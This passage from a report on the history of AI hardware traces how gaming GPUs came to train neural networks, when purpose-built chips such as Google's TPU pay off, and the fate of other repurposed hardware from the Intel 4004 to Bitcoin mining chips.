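Other changes are harder to explain by games. The GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240 cores in 30 groups. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes a small memory shared by the cores in each group, which supplied data at about 1,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 100 for the card's main memory. This was much like the fast local storage that Fatahalian and colleagues had found lacking. The same generation of chips introduced hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists often need but games rarely do. By 2008, then, Nvidia was designing partly for customers outside gaming, though they were mostly simulating fluids and molecules.

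### Neural networks on gaming cards

Before all of this, Oh and Jung ran a small neural network on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to find text in images. The network had 30 units in each hidden layer. The card was about 20 times as fast as a CPU, and it spent almost nine tenths of its time turning the data into textures and very little on the multiplication. The network had already been trained, so the experiment showed only that a GPU could run a trained network.

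Buck was also one of the first to train a neural network on a GPU. With Steinkraus and Simard, two Microsoft researchers, he wrote a program that learned to recognize handwritten digits. Their paper, *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), reports that an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained their largest network 3.3 times as fast as plain code on a Pentium 4. But Intel's mathematics library made the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast as the plain code, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times as fast as well-written CPU code. The Pentium was faster than the GPU on their smallest network.

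A year later, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues got a similar result with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), they rearranged the calculation as a matrix multiplication. This alone made the networks run 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU. Using a GPU increased the speedup to 3.1 to 4.1 times, so better programming contributed more than the change of chip.

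The gap was much wider by 2009. Raina and colleagues trained networks with up to 45 million weights on a GTX 280 and compared its speed with that of a dual-core CPU running a highly optimized library. The GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast, with the biggest gains on the biggest networks. It processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. To reach these speeds, they had to keep the weights on the card permanently. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices and moved the data on and off the card each time, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the total time.

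Others reported comparable gains that year. Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, measured convolutions running 125 to 150 times as fast on a GPU as on an Intel Core 2 Duo. Scherer and Behnke, working in Bonn, sped up training about a hundredfold (*Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, 2009). But the extra speed didn't necessarily make a network more accurate. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes a network that learned in 20 minutes to sort small pictures into ten classes. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 65% for Krizhevsky's best result with other methods.

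Within two years, accuracy had also improved. A group in Switzerland used GPUs to train deeper convolutional networks, and *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports the best published results at the time on three standard tests. The error rate was 0.35% on handwritten digits and 19.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes.

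In 2012 Krizhevsky entered a much larger network, now called AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet competition for recognizing objects in photographs. He had trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. AlexNet beat the hand-coded entries by a wide margin, and by 2015 all the top entries used GPUs, according to *NVIDIA and the battle for the future of AI chips* (Kobie, 2021).

Google researchers had meanwhile used CPUs, training a network with a billion connections in 2012 on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores. After three days, the network had learned to detect faces and cats from unlabeled YouTube images. Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a similar network in a couple of days on three machines, each with four Nvidia GTX 680 gaming cards (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). One unit in their network could tell faces from other images with 88% accuracy.

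Coates and colleagues had to fit the network to the chip. Their first code ran at about 300 billion FLOP/s on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They then made groups of units take input from the same patch of the image, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications and roughly doubled or tripled the speed. Steinkraus and colleagues had made a related choice in 2005, when they rejected several other kinds of machine learning, including decision trees, because those methods read from memory too often to suit a GPU. Hooker calls it a hardware lottery when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware.

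### The redesign for AI

Nvidia began adapting its chips to neural networks in 2016. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, its GPU cores gained hardware support for 16-bit arithmetic with that year's Pascal design. Lower precision makes arithmetic faster, but AI programs previously had to emulate this format in software.

The Volta design of 2017 added Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units described earlier. They multiply 16-bit numbers but can add up the products in 32 bits. The extra precision matters because training changes each weight by tiny amounts, which low precision can round away. Steinkraus and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2005, when a network trained on an ATI card with 24-bit arithmetic made about twice as many errors as one trained on a CPU.

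By this point Nvidia also had a competitor that had started from AI, because Google had announced the TPU in May 2016.

### Was it an accident?

Hooker calls the GPU's role in AI a "hardware fluke" and compares it to the phonograph, which Edison intended for recording the last words of dying people. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads deep learning research at Nvidia and was one of Coates's co-authors, told Kobie that the company's position "is not an accident." He complained that in almost every story, Nvidia was lucky to find a new market for its existing chips. He said he had worked on GPUs for AI as a graduate student at Berkeley, before he joined Nvidia in 2008.

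Hooker mostly explains why a chip for games suited neural networks at all, while Catanzaro mostly explains why Nvidia ended up selling it. Catanzaro has an interest in crediting his employer's strategy, but the record largely supports him from about 2005. Nvidia had by then hired Brook's creator, and it later paid for CUDA and for circuits that games didn't need. The record supports Hooker for the 1990s, when nobody was designing graphics chips with neural networks in mind.

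One popular version of the story gives chance too large a role. In Kobie's telling, Dally had breakfast in 2010 with Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was working on Google's cat detector, and bet that a few GPUs could replace the detector's thousands of CPUs. Dally then asked Catanzaro to do it. The breakfast may have started a collaboration, but Ng already knew what GPUs could do, because he had co-written the 2009 paper that trained networks on a GTX 280.

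Two factual errors in Hooker's essay don't affect its argument. Hooker dates Gordon Moore's article on transistor counts to 1969, although the essay's own citation has the correct year, 1965. Hooker also writes that Coates and colleagues used two CPU cores and four GPUs, but their three machines had 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs.

The essay's list of works that repurposed GPUs to train deep neural networks is more misleading. It includes Fatahalian and colleagues, who studied only matrix multiplication and found GPUs less efficient than CPUs, and Oh and Jung, who didn't train anything on the GPU. The shift to neural networks was slower and less certain than the essay implies, and much of the GPU's advantage came from changes to the chip after 2004.

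Between 2004 and 2011, researchers in Seoul, at Microsoft, at Stanford and in Toronto, Bonn and Switzerland all put neural networks on GPUs. Without any one of these groups, the result would probably have been much the same, because others were doing similar work, sometimes without knowing of each other. They were not fully independent; Oh and Jung, for example, borrowed their matrix method from Moravanszky. But Krizhevsky wrote in 2009 that he had found no other GPU code for the kind of convolution he needed, so he apparently didn't know of Chellapilla's work three years earlier.

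It is much harder to see how graphics chips would have come to run neural networks without the games market. That market made a highly parallel chip cheap, at $200 to $500 for a high-end card in 2005, and it paid for a faster one every year or two. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning usually ended "in disaster" because it was expensive, poorly documented and soon obsolete. One of them had seen this happen with several kinds of machine. Hooker likewise argues that neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s failed partly because they had no consumer market. Merrimac is some evidence that somebody would have wanted a stream processor even without games, but it never became a product.

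The 12- to 72-fold lead that Raina and colleagues measured equals 3.6 to 6.2 doublings. If CPUs doubled in speed every two years, they would have taken roughly 7 to 12 years to catch up with a 2008 graphics card. The delay might have been longer, because single CPU cores were already running into limits on power, but a company that could buy more machines, as Google did in 2012, would not have had to wait that long. Without games, deep learning might therefore have begun at about the same time inside a few rich companies, and years later in universities.

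Nvidia's lead over ATI looks more like the result of small events in Arthur's sense. Oh and Jung used an ATI card in 2004. In the 2005 tests, ATI's Radeon X800 was the fastest chip for running a trained network, at up to 3.4 times the speed of the plain CPU code, compared with 1.4 times for Nvidia's card. The X800 was unsuitable for training mainly because it used 24-bit arithmetic where Nvidia's card used 32-bit, and Steinkraus and colleagues expected ATI to fix this in its next generation. Nvidia's later investment in CUDA was deliberate, so luck can't explain the whole gap, but it is still easier to imagine a different company leading than a different type of chip.

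### What a forecaster could have said

In 2000, a good forecaster might have looked for a cheap parallel chip to run the neural networks of 2020. Researchers had argued since the 1980s that such networks needed massive parallelism, and the failures of specialized machines suggested that the chip would also need a mass market. Graphics chips were a candidate, but they had fixed functions and one-byte colors.

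A forecaster in 2000 who named graphics chips as the winner would have had to expect that neural networks would become important, that graphics chips would become programmable and precise enough to run them, that these chips would keep improving faster than CPUs, and that no purpose-built chip would take the market first. If these four developments were independent and each had an even chance, the probability of all four would be about 6%. The exact figure is arbitrary, but it illustrates how an informed person in 2000 could have mentioned the GPU without expecting it to win.

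By 2006, Steinkraus and colleagues had predicted that the GPU's lead over the CPU would grow with each generation and that GPUs would become easier to program. They also argued that manufacturers had strong reasons to make their chips more general. They were right on all three points. Their forecast was based on a trend anyone could check. GPUs were improving faster than CPUs, and the latest GPUs had doubled their program's speed.

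The GPU was a reasonable favorite for anyone who wanted to train a large network cheaply, despite Fatahalian's results and the GPU's small lead over good CPU code. It was much less clear how many people would want to train one. Steinkraus and colleagues had handwriting and printed text in mind, and nothing in their results suggested that neural networks would one day justify designing a new chip.

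After the ImageNet result in 2012, the type of chip used for neural networks was fairly easy to forecast for the next few years. The founders of the British chip company Graphcore told Kobie that investors they met in 2015 asked what AI was. By early 2016, similar investors were eager to fund AI but not chips, because they thought Nvidia had the industry covered. In 2021, the analyst Karl Freund still estimated Nvidia's share of the AI training market at nearly 100%.

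Sales would have been much harder to forecast in 2012, because they depended on how useful the networks became and how much companies spent on them. Even in the financial year before Kobie's article, when Nvidia sold $6.7 billion of data-center GPUs, graphics and gaming brought in more.

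## When do chips built for neural networks pay off?

Steinkraus and colleagues had good reason to distrust dedicated hardware in 2005. Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments had all made products for running neural networks by the 1990s, according to a list from SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. Many were far faster than the ordinary computers of their day, but nearly all disappeared.

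### Fast chips that failed

Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine of 1985, one of the most famous parallel computers of the period, for symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts. It had up to 65,536 simple processors, but Hooker notes that its design favored logic programming and suited neural networks poorly. A later model topped the first list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 1993. The company relied on money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and went bankrupt when that money ended.

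Intel's ETANN, announced in 1989, was a neural-network chip that stored each weight as a voltage and added up the products of weights and inputs as electric currents. It had 64 neurons and 10,240 weights, according to the Computer History Museum. It could multiply by all the weights in about 5 microseconds, a rate of 2 billion multiplications per second, according to Hammerstrom's *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures*. Kidder and Seligson (1993), in *Fast Recognition of Noisy Digits*, used it to read printed digits with an error rate of 0.9%, with another 3.7% rejected as unreadable.

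But ETANN was awkward to train, its results shifted with temperature and voltage, and there was little demand for it. The columnist John Dvorak wrote at the time that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." Intel replaced it with a digital chip, the Ni1000, which was about five times as fast but could run only one family of algorithms. Ordinary processors soon overtook the Ni1000 too.

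Bell Labs' ANNA chip had a clear use in reading handwritten digits on envelopes and checks. LeCun, who was in the group, recalls in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the chip ran a realistic network about 500 times as fast as the best workstations. It could read 1,000 characters per second, and Säckinger, Boser and colleagues found in *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition* (1992) that it made about as many errors as a full-precision simulation, around 5%.

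AT&T nevertheless chose to run the networks as software on digital signal processors, which manufacturers already sold in large numbers for other purposes. ANNA's lead over these processors was smaller. Sackinger, Boser and Jackel report in *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip* that adding ANNA to a signal processor made it 10 to 100 times as fast. LeCun writes that within two years FPGAs could match ANNA's speed. By the late 1990s, the group's software was reading 10% to 20% of US bank checks without the chip.

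Adaptive Solutions, which Hammerstrom founded, shipped its first CNAPS system in December 1991. Each chip had 64 small processors that carried out the same instruction on different numbers, much like a GPU. CNAPS could train networks as well as run them, and Hammerstrom puts its peak speed at about 1,000 times that of the fastest workstation. One of the company's best-selling products was an accelerator card for Adobe Photoshop. By 1996 desktop processors were much faster, Intel was about to add instructions that handled several numbers at once, and customers stopped buying CNAPS.

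CNAPS lost its market in about five years, though a thousandfold lead should have lasted longer. Hammerstrom says desktop chips were doubling in speed every 18 to 24 months in the mid-1990s. At that pace, they would have needed 15 to 20 years to become 1,000 times as fast.

Much of the explanation is Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a chip speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole job speeds up by

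$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In Hammerstrom's example, a chip that does 20% of a speech-recognition job 1,000 times as fast makes the whole job only 25% faster. A more flexible chip that does 80% of the job just 20 times as fast makes the whole job about four times as fast. The CNAPS Photoshop card was limited like the first chip, because it was slow to move images on and off the chip. Whether a special chip pays off therefore depends on its speedup for the whole job, which may be a small fraction of the advertised speedup.

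### The break-even calculation

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, work out how many special chips a buyer must need before designing one is worthwhile. A special chip starts with a lead over ordinary processors, but ordinary processors keep improving. If they improve by 48% a year, as US government price statistics suggest they did per dollar from 2000 to 2004, they make up a tenfold lead in

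$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.48} \approx 5.9 \text{ years}$$

The same statistics show improvement of only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, partly because smaller transistors no longer allowed much higher clock speeds. At that rate, the same lead would last about 30 years.

The special chip also has to cover its design cost. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a design costs $30 million on an older process node, that each chip then costs $50 to make, and that an ordinary processor costs $100 and lasts four years. If the buyer needs $N$ special chips, each costs $50 plus its share of the $30 million. For the price of one, the buyer could instead purchase a series of ordinary processors, each better than the last. If that series would last $T$ years and ordinary processors improve at a yearly rate $\lambda$, the special chip breaks even when its initial speed advantage equals the average speed of the series,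 relative to today's ordinary processor:

$$\text{speed advantage} = \frac{(1+\lambda)^T - 1}{T \ln(1+\lambda)}, \qquad T = 4 \times \frac{50 + 30{,}000{,}000/N}{100}$$

Suppose the special chip is ten times as fast as an ordinary processor and the buyer needs 167,000 of them. Each chip's share of the design cost is about $180, which brings its total cost to $230, the price of 2.3 ordinary processors. Used one after another, those would last 9.2 years. If ordinary processors get 48% faster each year, they are about 37 times as fast at the end of that period as at the start, and their speed averages about ten times the starting value. The two options are therefore equally good, and with a larger order the special chip is the better choice.

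These are the break-even volumes that Thompson and Spanuth report:

| Speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

The last column assumes that a special chip stays in service for 46 years, longer than anyone keeps one. A buyer of 27,000 special chips would pay about $1,160 for each, as much as for 11.6 ordinary processors. The model compares the special chip with those processors used one after another over the 46 years.

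A buyer can also run a neural network on ten ordinary processors side by side. A special chip that is ten times as fast and also lasts four years is then worth up to $1,000, ignoring electricity, and breaks even at about 32,000 units. In this case, improvements in ordinary processors matter mainly while engineers are developing the special chip, which Hooker says takes two to three years. If ordinary processors improve by 48% a year for two and a half years, a planned tenfold lead shrinks to less than fourfold, and the break-even volume rises to about 92,000. At 8% a year, it rises only to about 39,000. The slowdown still favors special chips, but it cuts the break-even volume by a factor of about 2.4 instead of six.

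Rewriting software adds another cost. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 per line, a 100,000-line program costs about $1 million to rewrite for a new chip, and Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. Buyers who have paid this once are reluctant to pay it again to switch back. Thompson and Spanuth also expect the move to specialized chips to reinforce itself. When large buyers leave the market for ordinary processors, manufacturers have less money to improve them, which gives the remaining buyers more reason to leave. The increasing returns that Arthur describes, which once favored the CPU, then start to work against it.

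### Google's TPU

Google had discussed special chips since 2006 and repeatedly decided against them. Its data centers had spare capacity, so the few applications that could use such chips already ran almost for free. This changed in 2013, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centers to run the neural networks that recognize speech. It began designing a chip for running networks, bought GPUs for training them, and had the first TPUs running 15 months later. The engineers had started with FPGAs but dropped them because GPUs were faster.

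The main part of the first TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units, each doing one multiply-and-add per clock cycle. Engineers call this a systolic array because data pulses through it like blood pumped by the heart. The idea was decades old. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson had described such arrays by 1980, and Siemens used one in its SYNAPSE-1 neural computer in the early 1990s.

The two-by-two multiplication from the start of this report shows how it works. The chip first loads the four weights into a grid of four units, with one row for each input and one column for each output. The top row holds the weights 2 and 3, which apply to the first input, and the bottom row holds 1 and 4, which apply to the second. Inputs then enter from the left and move one unit to the right each cycle. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the sum arriving from above and passes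 the result down. The second input enters one cycle after the first, so that it meets the right sum. The first item has the values 1 and 3, and the second has 2 and 5:

| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 1) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×2 = 2 | | | |
| 2 | 2×2 = 4 | 1×3 = 3 | 2 + 3×1 = **5** | |
| 3 | | 2×3 = 6 | 4 + 5×1 = **9** | 3 + 3×4 = **15** |
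| 4 | | | | 6 + 5×4 = **26** |

The finished answers leave from the bottom row. The chip fetches each input from memory once and uses it in every column, or 256 times in the full-size grid. This saves a lot of energy, because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying. The TPU also uses 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for running a network. It leaves out most of the circuitry that lets a CPU handle varied programs, so control logic takes up 2% of the chip.

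Jouppi and colleagues compared Google's TPU with an Intel server CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU on six networks that represented 95% of the TPU's workload at Google. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the two GPU chips on a K80 card. Its speed relative to the GPU ranged from no faster on one network to 60 times as fast on another. Per watt, TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work as GPU servers, or 25 to 29 times as much excluding the power used by the host CPUs.

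Some of the TPU's lead came from Google's requirements. Users notice delays, so the developers of one network wanted 99% of its answers within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the GPU reached only 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80%. The CPU was also at a disadvantage, because most of its tests used floating-point arithmetic. On the one network that Google's engineers converted to 8-bit numbers, the CPU ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the other networks sped up as much, the TPU's efficiency lead over the CPU, excluding host power, would fall from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

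Google seems to have met the conditions of the break-even model easily. Thompson and Spanuth cite expert estimates that designing the chip cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than doubling Google's data centers would have cost. Google was also its own customer, so it could estimate demand before paying for the design. Rewriting the six networks cost very little. They were 100 to 1,500 lines long, so at $11 per line each cost at most $16,500, and the much larger programs around them stayed on CPUs.

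The model is less useful for predicting whether the TPU would keep its lead over GPUs, which were improving much faster than CPUs. The TPU's peak speed was 92 trillion operations per second, compared with 2.8 trillion for the K80 chip as Google ran it. By the time Jouppi and colleagues published, Nvidia had the P40, which could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The TPU's lead in peak speed had shrunk from 33-fold to twofold in about two years. The P40's rated power was more than three times the TPU's, so by these figures the TPU was still over six times as efficient.

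Google's second TPU, released in 2017, added floating-point arithmetic because training requires more precision than 8-bit whole numbers offer. It also had much faster memory. Jouppi and colleagues had found that faster memory would have helped the first TPU more than a higher clock speed or a larger grid. Thompson and Spanuth report that the second TPU was eight times as fast as leading GPUs at training a large translation model, though this is a single task.

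In June 2017, the same month Jouppi and colleagues were due to present their results, other Google researchers published the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers later replaced the networks that Google's translation service had run on the first TPU. The TPU remained useful because nearly all the arithmetic in transformers is also matrix multiplication.

### Three bets on memory

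CNAPS kept all the weights on the chip, where the processors could reach them quickly. This limited the chip to networks that fit into 4 kilobytes per processor, or 256 kilobytes in total. Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras, all founded around 2016, took a similar approach with far more memory.

Graphcore's first chip had about 300 megabytes of on-chip memory spread among more than a thousand independent cores. The company expected networks to become more irregular, with many small calculations that don't fit neatly into large matrices. Jonathan Ross, who had worked on the first TPU and is one of Jouppi's co-authors, founded Groq. Its chip had 230 megabytes of on-chip memory and followed a schedule that software fixed in advance, down to the clock cycle. Cerebras made a single chip from most of a silicon wafer, and the first version, in 2019, had 18 gigabytes of on-chip memory. A chip that large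 always has defects, so Cerebras included spare cores, much as Adaptive Solutions had put 80 processors on each CNAPS chip and needed only 64 to work.

These sizes were ample for the image-recognition networks of the time. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which take up 50 megabytes at 16 bits each. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, has 175 billion, which take up 350 gigabytes. Just storing them would require nearly 1,200 of Graphcore's first chips, over 1,500 of Groq's or 20 of Cerebras's wafers, but only five of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Nvidia launched that year.

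Graphcore suffered most. Its later chips had more memory, but language models grew much faster than that memory did, and their computation was mostly large, regular multiplications, which GPUs and TPUs already did well. SoftBank bought the company in July 2024, reportedly for less than its investors had put in.

Language models also created a demand that suited the other two. To generate each word, chips have to read all of a model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, which just fits on two of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Together these read about 6.7 terabytes per second, so they need 21 milliseconds per word and can't give any one user more than about 48 words per second. On-chip memory is many times faster. By early 2024 Groq had spread such a model over several hundred chips and was generating around 300 words per second.

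In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, and hired Ross and other senior staff, while Groq kept its cloud service. Cerebras had adapted to large models by storing the weights in separate memory during training and streaming them to the wafer. It later focused on running models quickly, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from it. Both companies designed their first chips years before chatbots became popular, so even these purpose-built chips owe much of their success to a use their designers had not planned for.

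### Timing and design

The break-even model explains fairly well why special chips struggled while ordinary processors were improving quickly, and why companies with huge, uniform workloads built them once that improvement slowed. Thompson and Spanuth count at least 12 start-ups making AI chips by 2017, and venture capitalists tripled their investment in such companies in 2016. These developments came before the paper, so they don't test the model as a forecast. But anyone could have done the same calculation in 2013 with the price statistics and Google's demand estimate.

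A forecaster can't use the model to predict which design will win, because the speed advantage is one of its inputs. In *On the Basis of Brain*, Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020) leave open even how many designs will win. In their model, buyers weigh a chip's speed and energy use against its flexibility, meaning the range of software it can run. One new type of chip may satisfy most buyers, or the market may split into different chips for different uses. The outcome depends on technical progress, software and what buyers turn out to want.

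A design's speed advantage depends on future workloads, which even specialists misjudged. Some people at Google suggested in 2014 that applications would tolerate slower responses in exchange for efficiency. But the developers of one network, who set a response-time limit of 10 milliseconds that year, tightened it to 7 when they moved the network to the TPU. Academic chip designers concentrated on convolutional networks. All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading 2016 conference covered convolutional networks, although these networks made up only about 5% of the TPU's work at Google.

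Hooker reports a rule of thumb that new hardware pays off only if the use it was built for lasts more than three years. Matrix multiplication easily met that condition, but the networks grew. To choose correctly between the TPU and Graphcore's chip in 2016, a forecaster would have had to foresee that the largest networks would grow several thousandfold within five years and still consist mainly of matrix multiplications.

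## What became of other hardware put to new uses?

The GPU's move from games to neural networks is well known because it succeeded. To judge how often such moves succeed, a forecaster also needs to know about hardware that was less successful in its new use, or successful only for a time.

### A chip for a calculator

In 1969 the Japanese calculator maker Busicom hired Intel, a memory-chip company less than a year old, to make chips for a range of desktop calculators. Busicom's engineers had planned seven specialized chips, according to *History of 4004*, by Faggin, Hoff and other designers of the 4004. Ted Hoff, Intel's liaison with Busicom, had worked on electronic neural networks at Stanford. He thought the plan was too complicated and needed expensive packages, and Intel had only four or five circuit designers. He proposed a small general-purpose processor instead, programmed to act as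 a calculator. Busicom agreed, and the processor became the 4004, the first microprocessor on the market.

The 4004 could be put to other uses because it was programmable, a feature Intel had wanted mainly to save design work. Busicom had exclusive rights to the chip at first. When it faced stiffer competition in 1971, it asked for lower prices, and in return Intel won the right to sell the chip to other customers. Faggin and colleagues date this to May, while EEJournal's *Say Happy 50th Birthday to the Microprocessor, Part 2* dates it to late September. Intel got the rights in two stages, which may explain the difference.

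Engineers had anticipated the microprocessor. Faggin and colleagues list a 1966 article that suggested a one-chip computer, though they also quote a 1969 paper that called integrating a whole system "too terrifying even to think about." By 1970 several organizations were close to building one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame* (2018). If Busicom had hired someone else, another company would probably have sold a microprocessor within a few years.

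Sales were harder to forecast. One Intel marketer reasoned that total minicomputer sales were 20,000 and that a latecomer might get 10% of them, or 2,000 computers, which was not worth the trouble. This was the wrong market to consider. In 1979 companies sold 75 million microprocessors, and only 329,000 of them went into microcomputers, according to History of Computer Communications. Three of the designers, Faggin, Hoff and Stanley Mazor, correctly expected the chip to go mostly into control devices. Intel's president, Robert Noyce, had also been asking customers who wanted custom circuits why they didn't just buy a computer and program it. EEJournal reports that they always said it would cost too much, which suggested that a cheap enough processor would sell.

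As with Nvidia and ATI, the winning company would have been even harder to predict than the type of chip. Intel's second microprocessor, the 8008, began as a chip for a computer terminal made by a company in San Antonio, Texas. The x86 processors in most of today's PCs descend from the 8008.

### The PlayStation 3's processor

Sony, Toshiba and IBM developed the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3. It had one ordinary core and eight vector units, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once. This made it attractive for scientific work, but it was slow at 64-bit arithmetic. IBM therefore made a variant with full 64-bit hardware, which eWeek's *IBM Aims for a Petaflop* (2008) calls essential for scientific applications.

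Los Alamos National Laboratory used about 12,000 of these chips and 6,000 ordinary AMD processors in a supercomputer called Roadrunner. In June 2008 it became the first machine on the list of the world's fastest supercomputers to exceed a quadrillion operations per second, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*. It cost $121 million, according to Physics Today's *World's first petaflop-capable supercomputer is retired* (2013).

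Roadrunner was hard to program. Each vector unit had its own small memory, and programmers had to write code to move data in and out of it and to divide the work between the Cell chips and the AMD processors. In 2009, IBM canceled the next Cell chip for supercomputers. Los Alamos shut Roadrunner down in March 2013, when it was still among the 25 fastest machines in the world. By then it was expensive to run, using 2,345 kilowatts while another supercomputer of about the same speed used 493, according to AIwire (2013).

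Beyond3D's *As Roadrunner Breaks Petaflop Barrier, Heterogeneous Computing in the Spotlight* (2008) reported that supercomputing specialists expected future gains to come from massive parallelism, mixtures of different processors, and chip designs driven by consumer products. The forecast was good, but these trends benefited GPUs more than Cell, so a forecaster who had identified them in 2008 could easily have chosen the wrong chip. By November 2010 the world's fastest supercomputer used Nvidia GPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the five fastest all used GPUs in June 2025.

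### Intel's graphics chip without graphics

Intel designed Larrabee to compete with Nvidia's and AMD's graphics cards. It combined many simple x86 cores, based on the Pentium of the 1990s, with wide vector units. Its main selling point was that programmers already knew how to write x86 code. In 2008 Pat Gelsinger, then a senior vice president at Intel, predicted that CUDA would become a footnote in the history of computing. He argued that programmers rarely accept a new way of programming in exchange for speed, and gave Cell as an example.

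In December 2009 Intel canceled the consumer graphics card, which was behind schedule. Intel adapted the design for supercomputers, keeping the many cores and vector units, and sold it as Xeon Phi from 2012. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, which had 48,000 Xeon Phi chips, was the world's fastest from June 2013 until June 2016. Intel released a version for neural networks in 2017, but began discontinuing the line the next year and had stopped shipping it by 2020.

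Old x86 programs ran on Xeon Phi, but they ran fast only if programmers reorganized them to use all the cores and vector units. Much of the advantage Gelsinger had expected therefore disappeared. Xeon Phi also had no sales to gamers to help cover its development costs, because Intel had canceled the product meant for them.

### FPGAs in data centers

Electronics companies used FPGAs, chips whose logic the buyer can reconfigure, mainly for prototypes and for products, such as telecommunications equipment, that sold too few units to justify a custom chip. Microsoft tried them in its data centers because it wanted faster hardware for services whose software kept changing. In 2014 its researchers described a trial on 1,632 servers, in which FPGAs let each server rank 95% more Bing search results without slowing responses.

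Microsoft began putting FPGAs in nearly all its new cloud servers in late 2015. It used them mostly to handle network traffic, but also to run neural networks. It later relied mainly on GPUs for AI, and in 2023 it announced a custom AI chip of its own. The FPGAs lasted longer in networking, where Microsoft regularly added features and could do so by reprogramming chips already in its servers.

In 2015 Intel agreed to pay $16.7 billion for the FPGA maker Altera and forecast that up to a third of servers at cloud companies would use FPGAs by 2020. But Amazon, the largest cloud company, designed custom chips for much of the same networking work. In 2025 Intel agreed to sell 51% of Altera in a deal that valued the company at $8.75 billion, about half what Intel had paid.

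### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared record of payments. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of payments to the record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. To win, a miner has to find a number that gives a result below a target when it is combined with the block's data and put twice through a fixed scrambling function called SHA-256. There is no known shortcut, so miners try one number after another. Each attempt, or hash, is independent of the others, so the work is easy to split among many processors.

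This search began on CPUs in January 2009. Taylor (2017) dates the first public mining program for GPUs to September 2010, the first open-source one for FPGAs to June 2011, and the first custom chip to January 2013. These are typical figures from Taylor's history, converted to a common unit of a billion hashes per second:

| Hardware | Price per billion hashes/s | Power per billion hashes/s |
|---|---|---|
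| GPU (AMD Radeon HD 7970) | $670 | 300 watts |
| Board with four FPGAs | $1,230 | 45 watts |
| Early custom chip on a USB stick | $150 | 7.6 watts |
| Custom-chip machine on sale in 2017 | $0.16 | 0.1 watts |

FPGAs cost more than GPUs of the same speed, so buyers had to recover the difference through lower electricity bills. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the FPGA board saved about $440 a year for every billion hashes per second and cost about $570 more, so recovering the difference took roughly 16 months. Custom chips arrived 19 months after the first open-source FPGA program, so anyone who bought FPGAs much after that program's release probably couldn't recover the extra cost in time. Gizmodo's *Digital Drills* describes a $2,000 FPGA machine launched in January 2013 with one sixtieth of the power of a cheaper custom-chip machine released a month later.

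Bitcoin's rules also make old hardware obsolete unusually fast. The network adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average, however much hardware is running. When some miners buy faster machines, everyone else earns less. Taylor found that the difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7% every two weeks, or nearly 30-fold a year. At that rate, a machine earns 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. Once its daily earnings fall below the daily cost of its electricity, its owner has to unplug it.

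GPUs lost this market mainly because the mining calculation never changes, so a designer can wire SHA-256 directly into silicon and leave out everything else. The design can also be cheap. Thompson and Spanuth assumed $30 million for a special chip, but ASICMiner, one of the first companies to make a mining chip, raised only about $160,000 by selling shares online. Its chip, made on an old 130-nanometer process, was still 40 times as energy-efficient as a 28-nanometer GPU.

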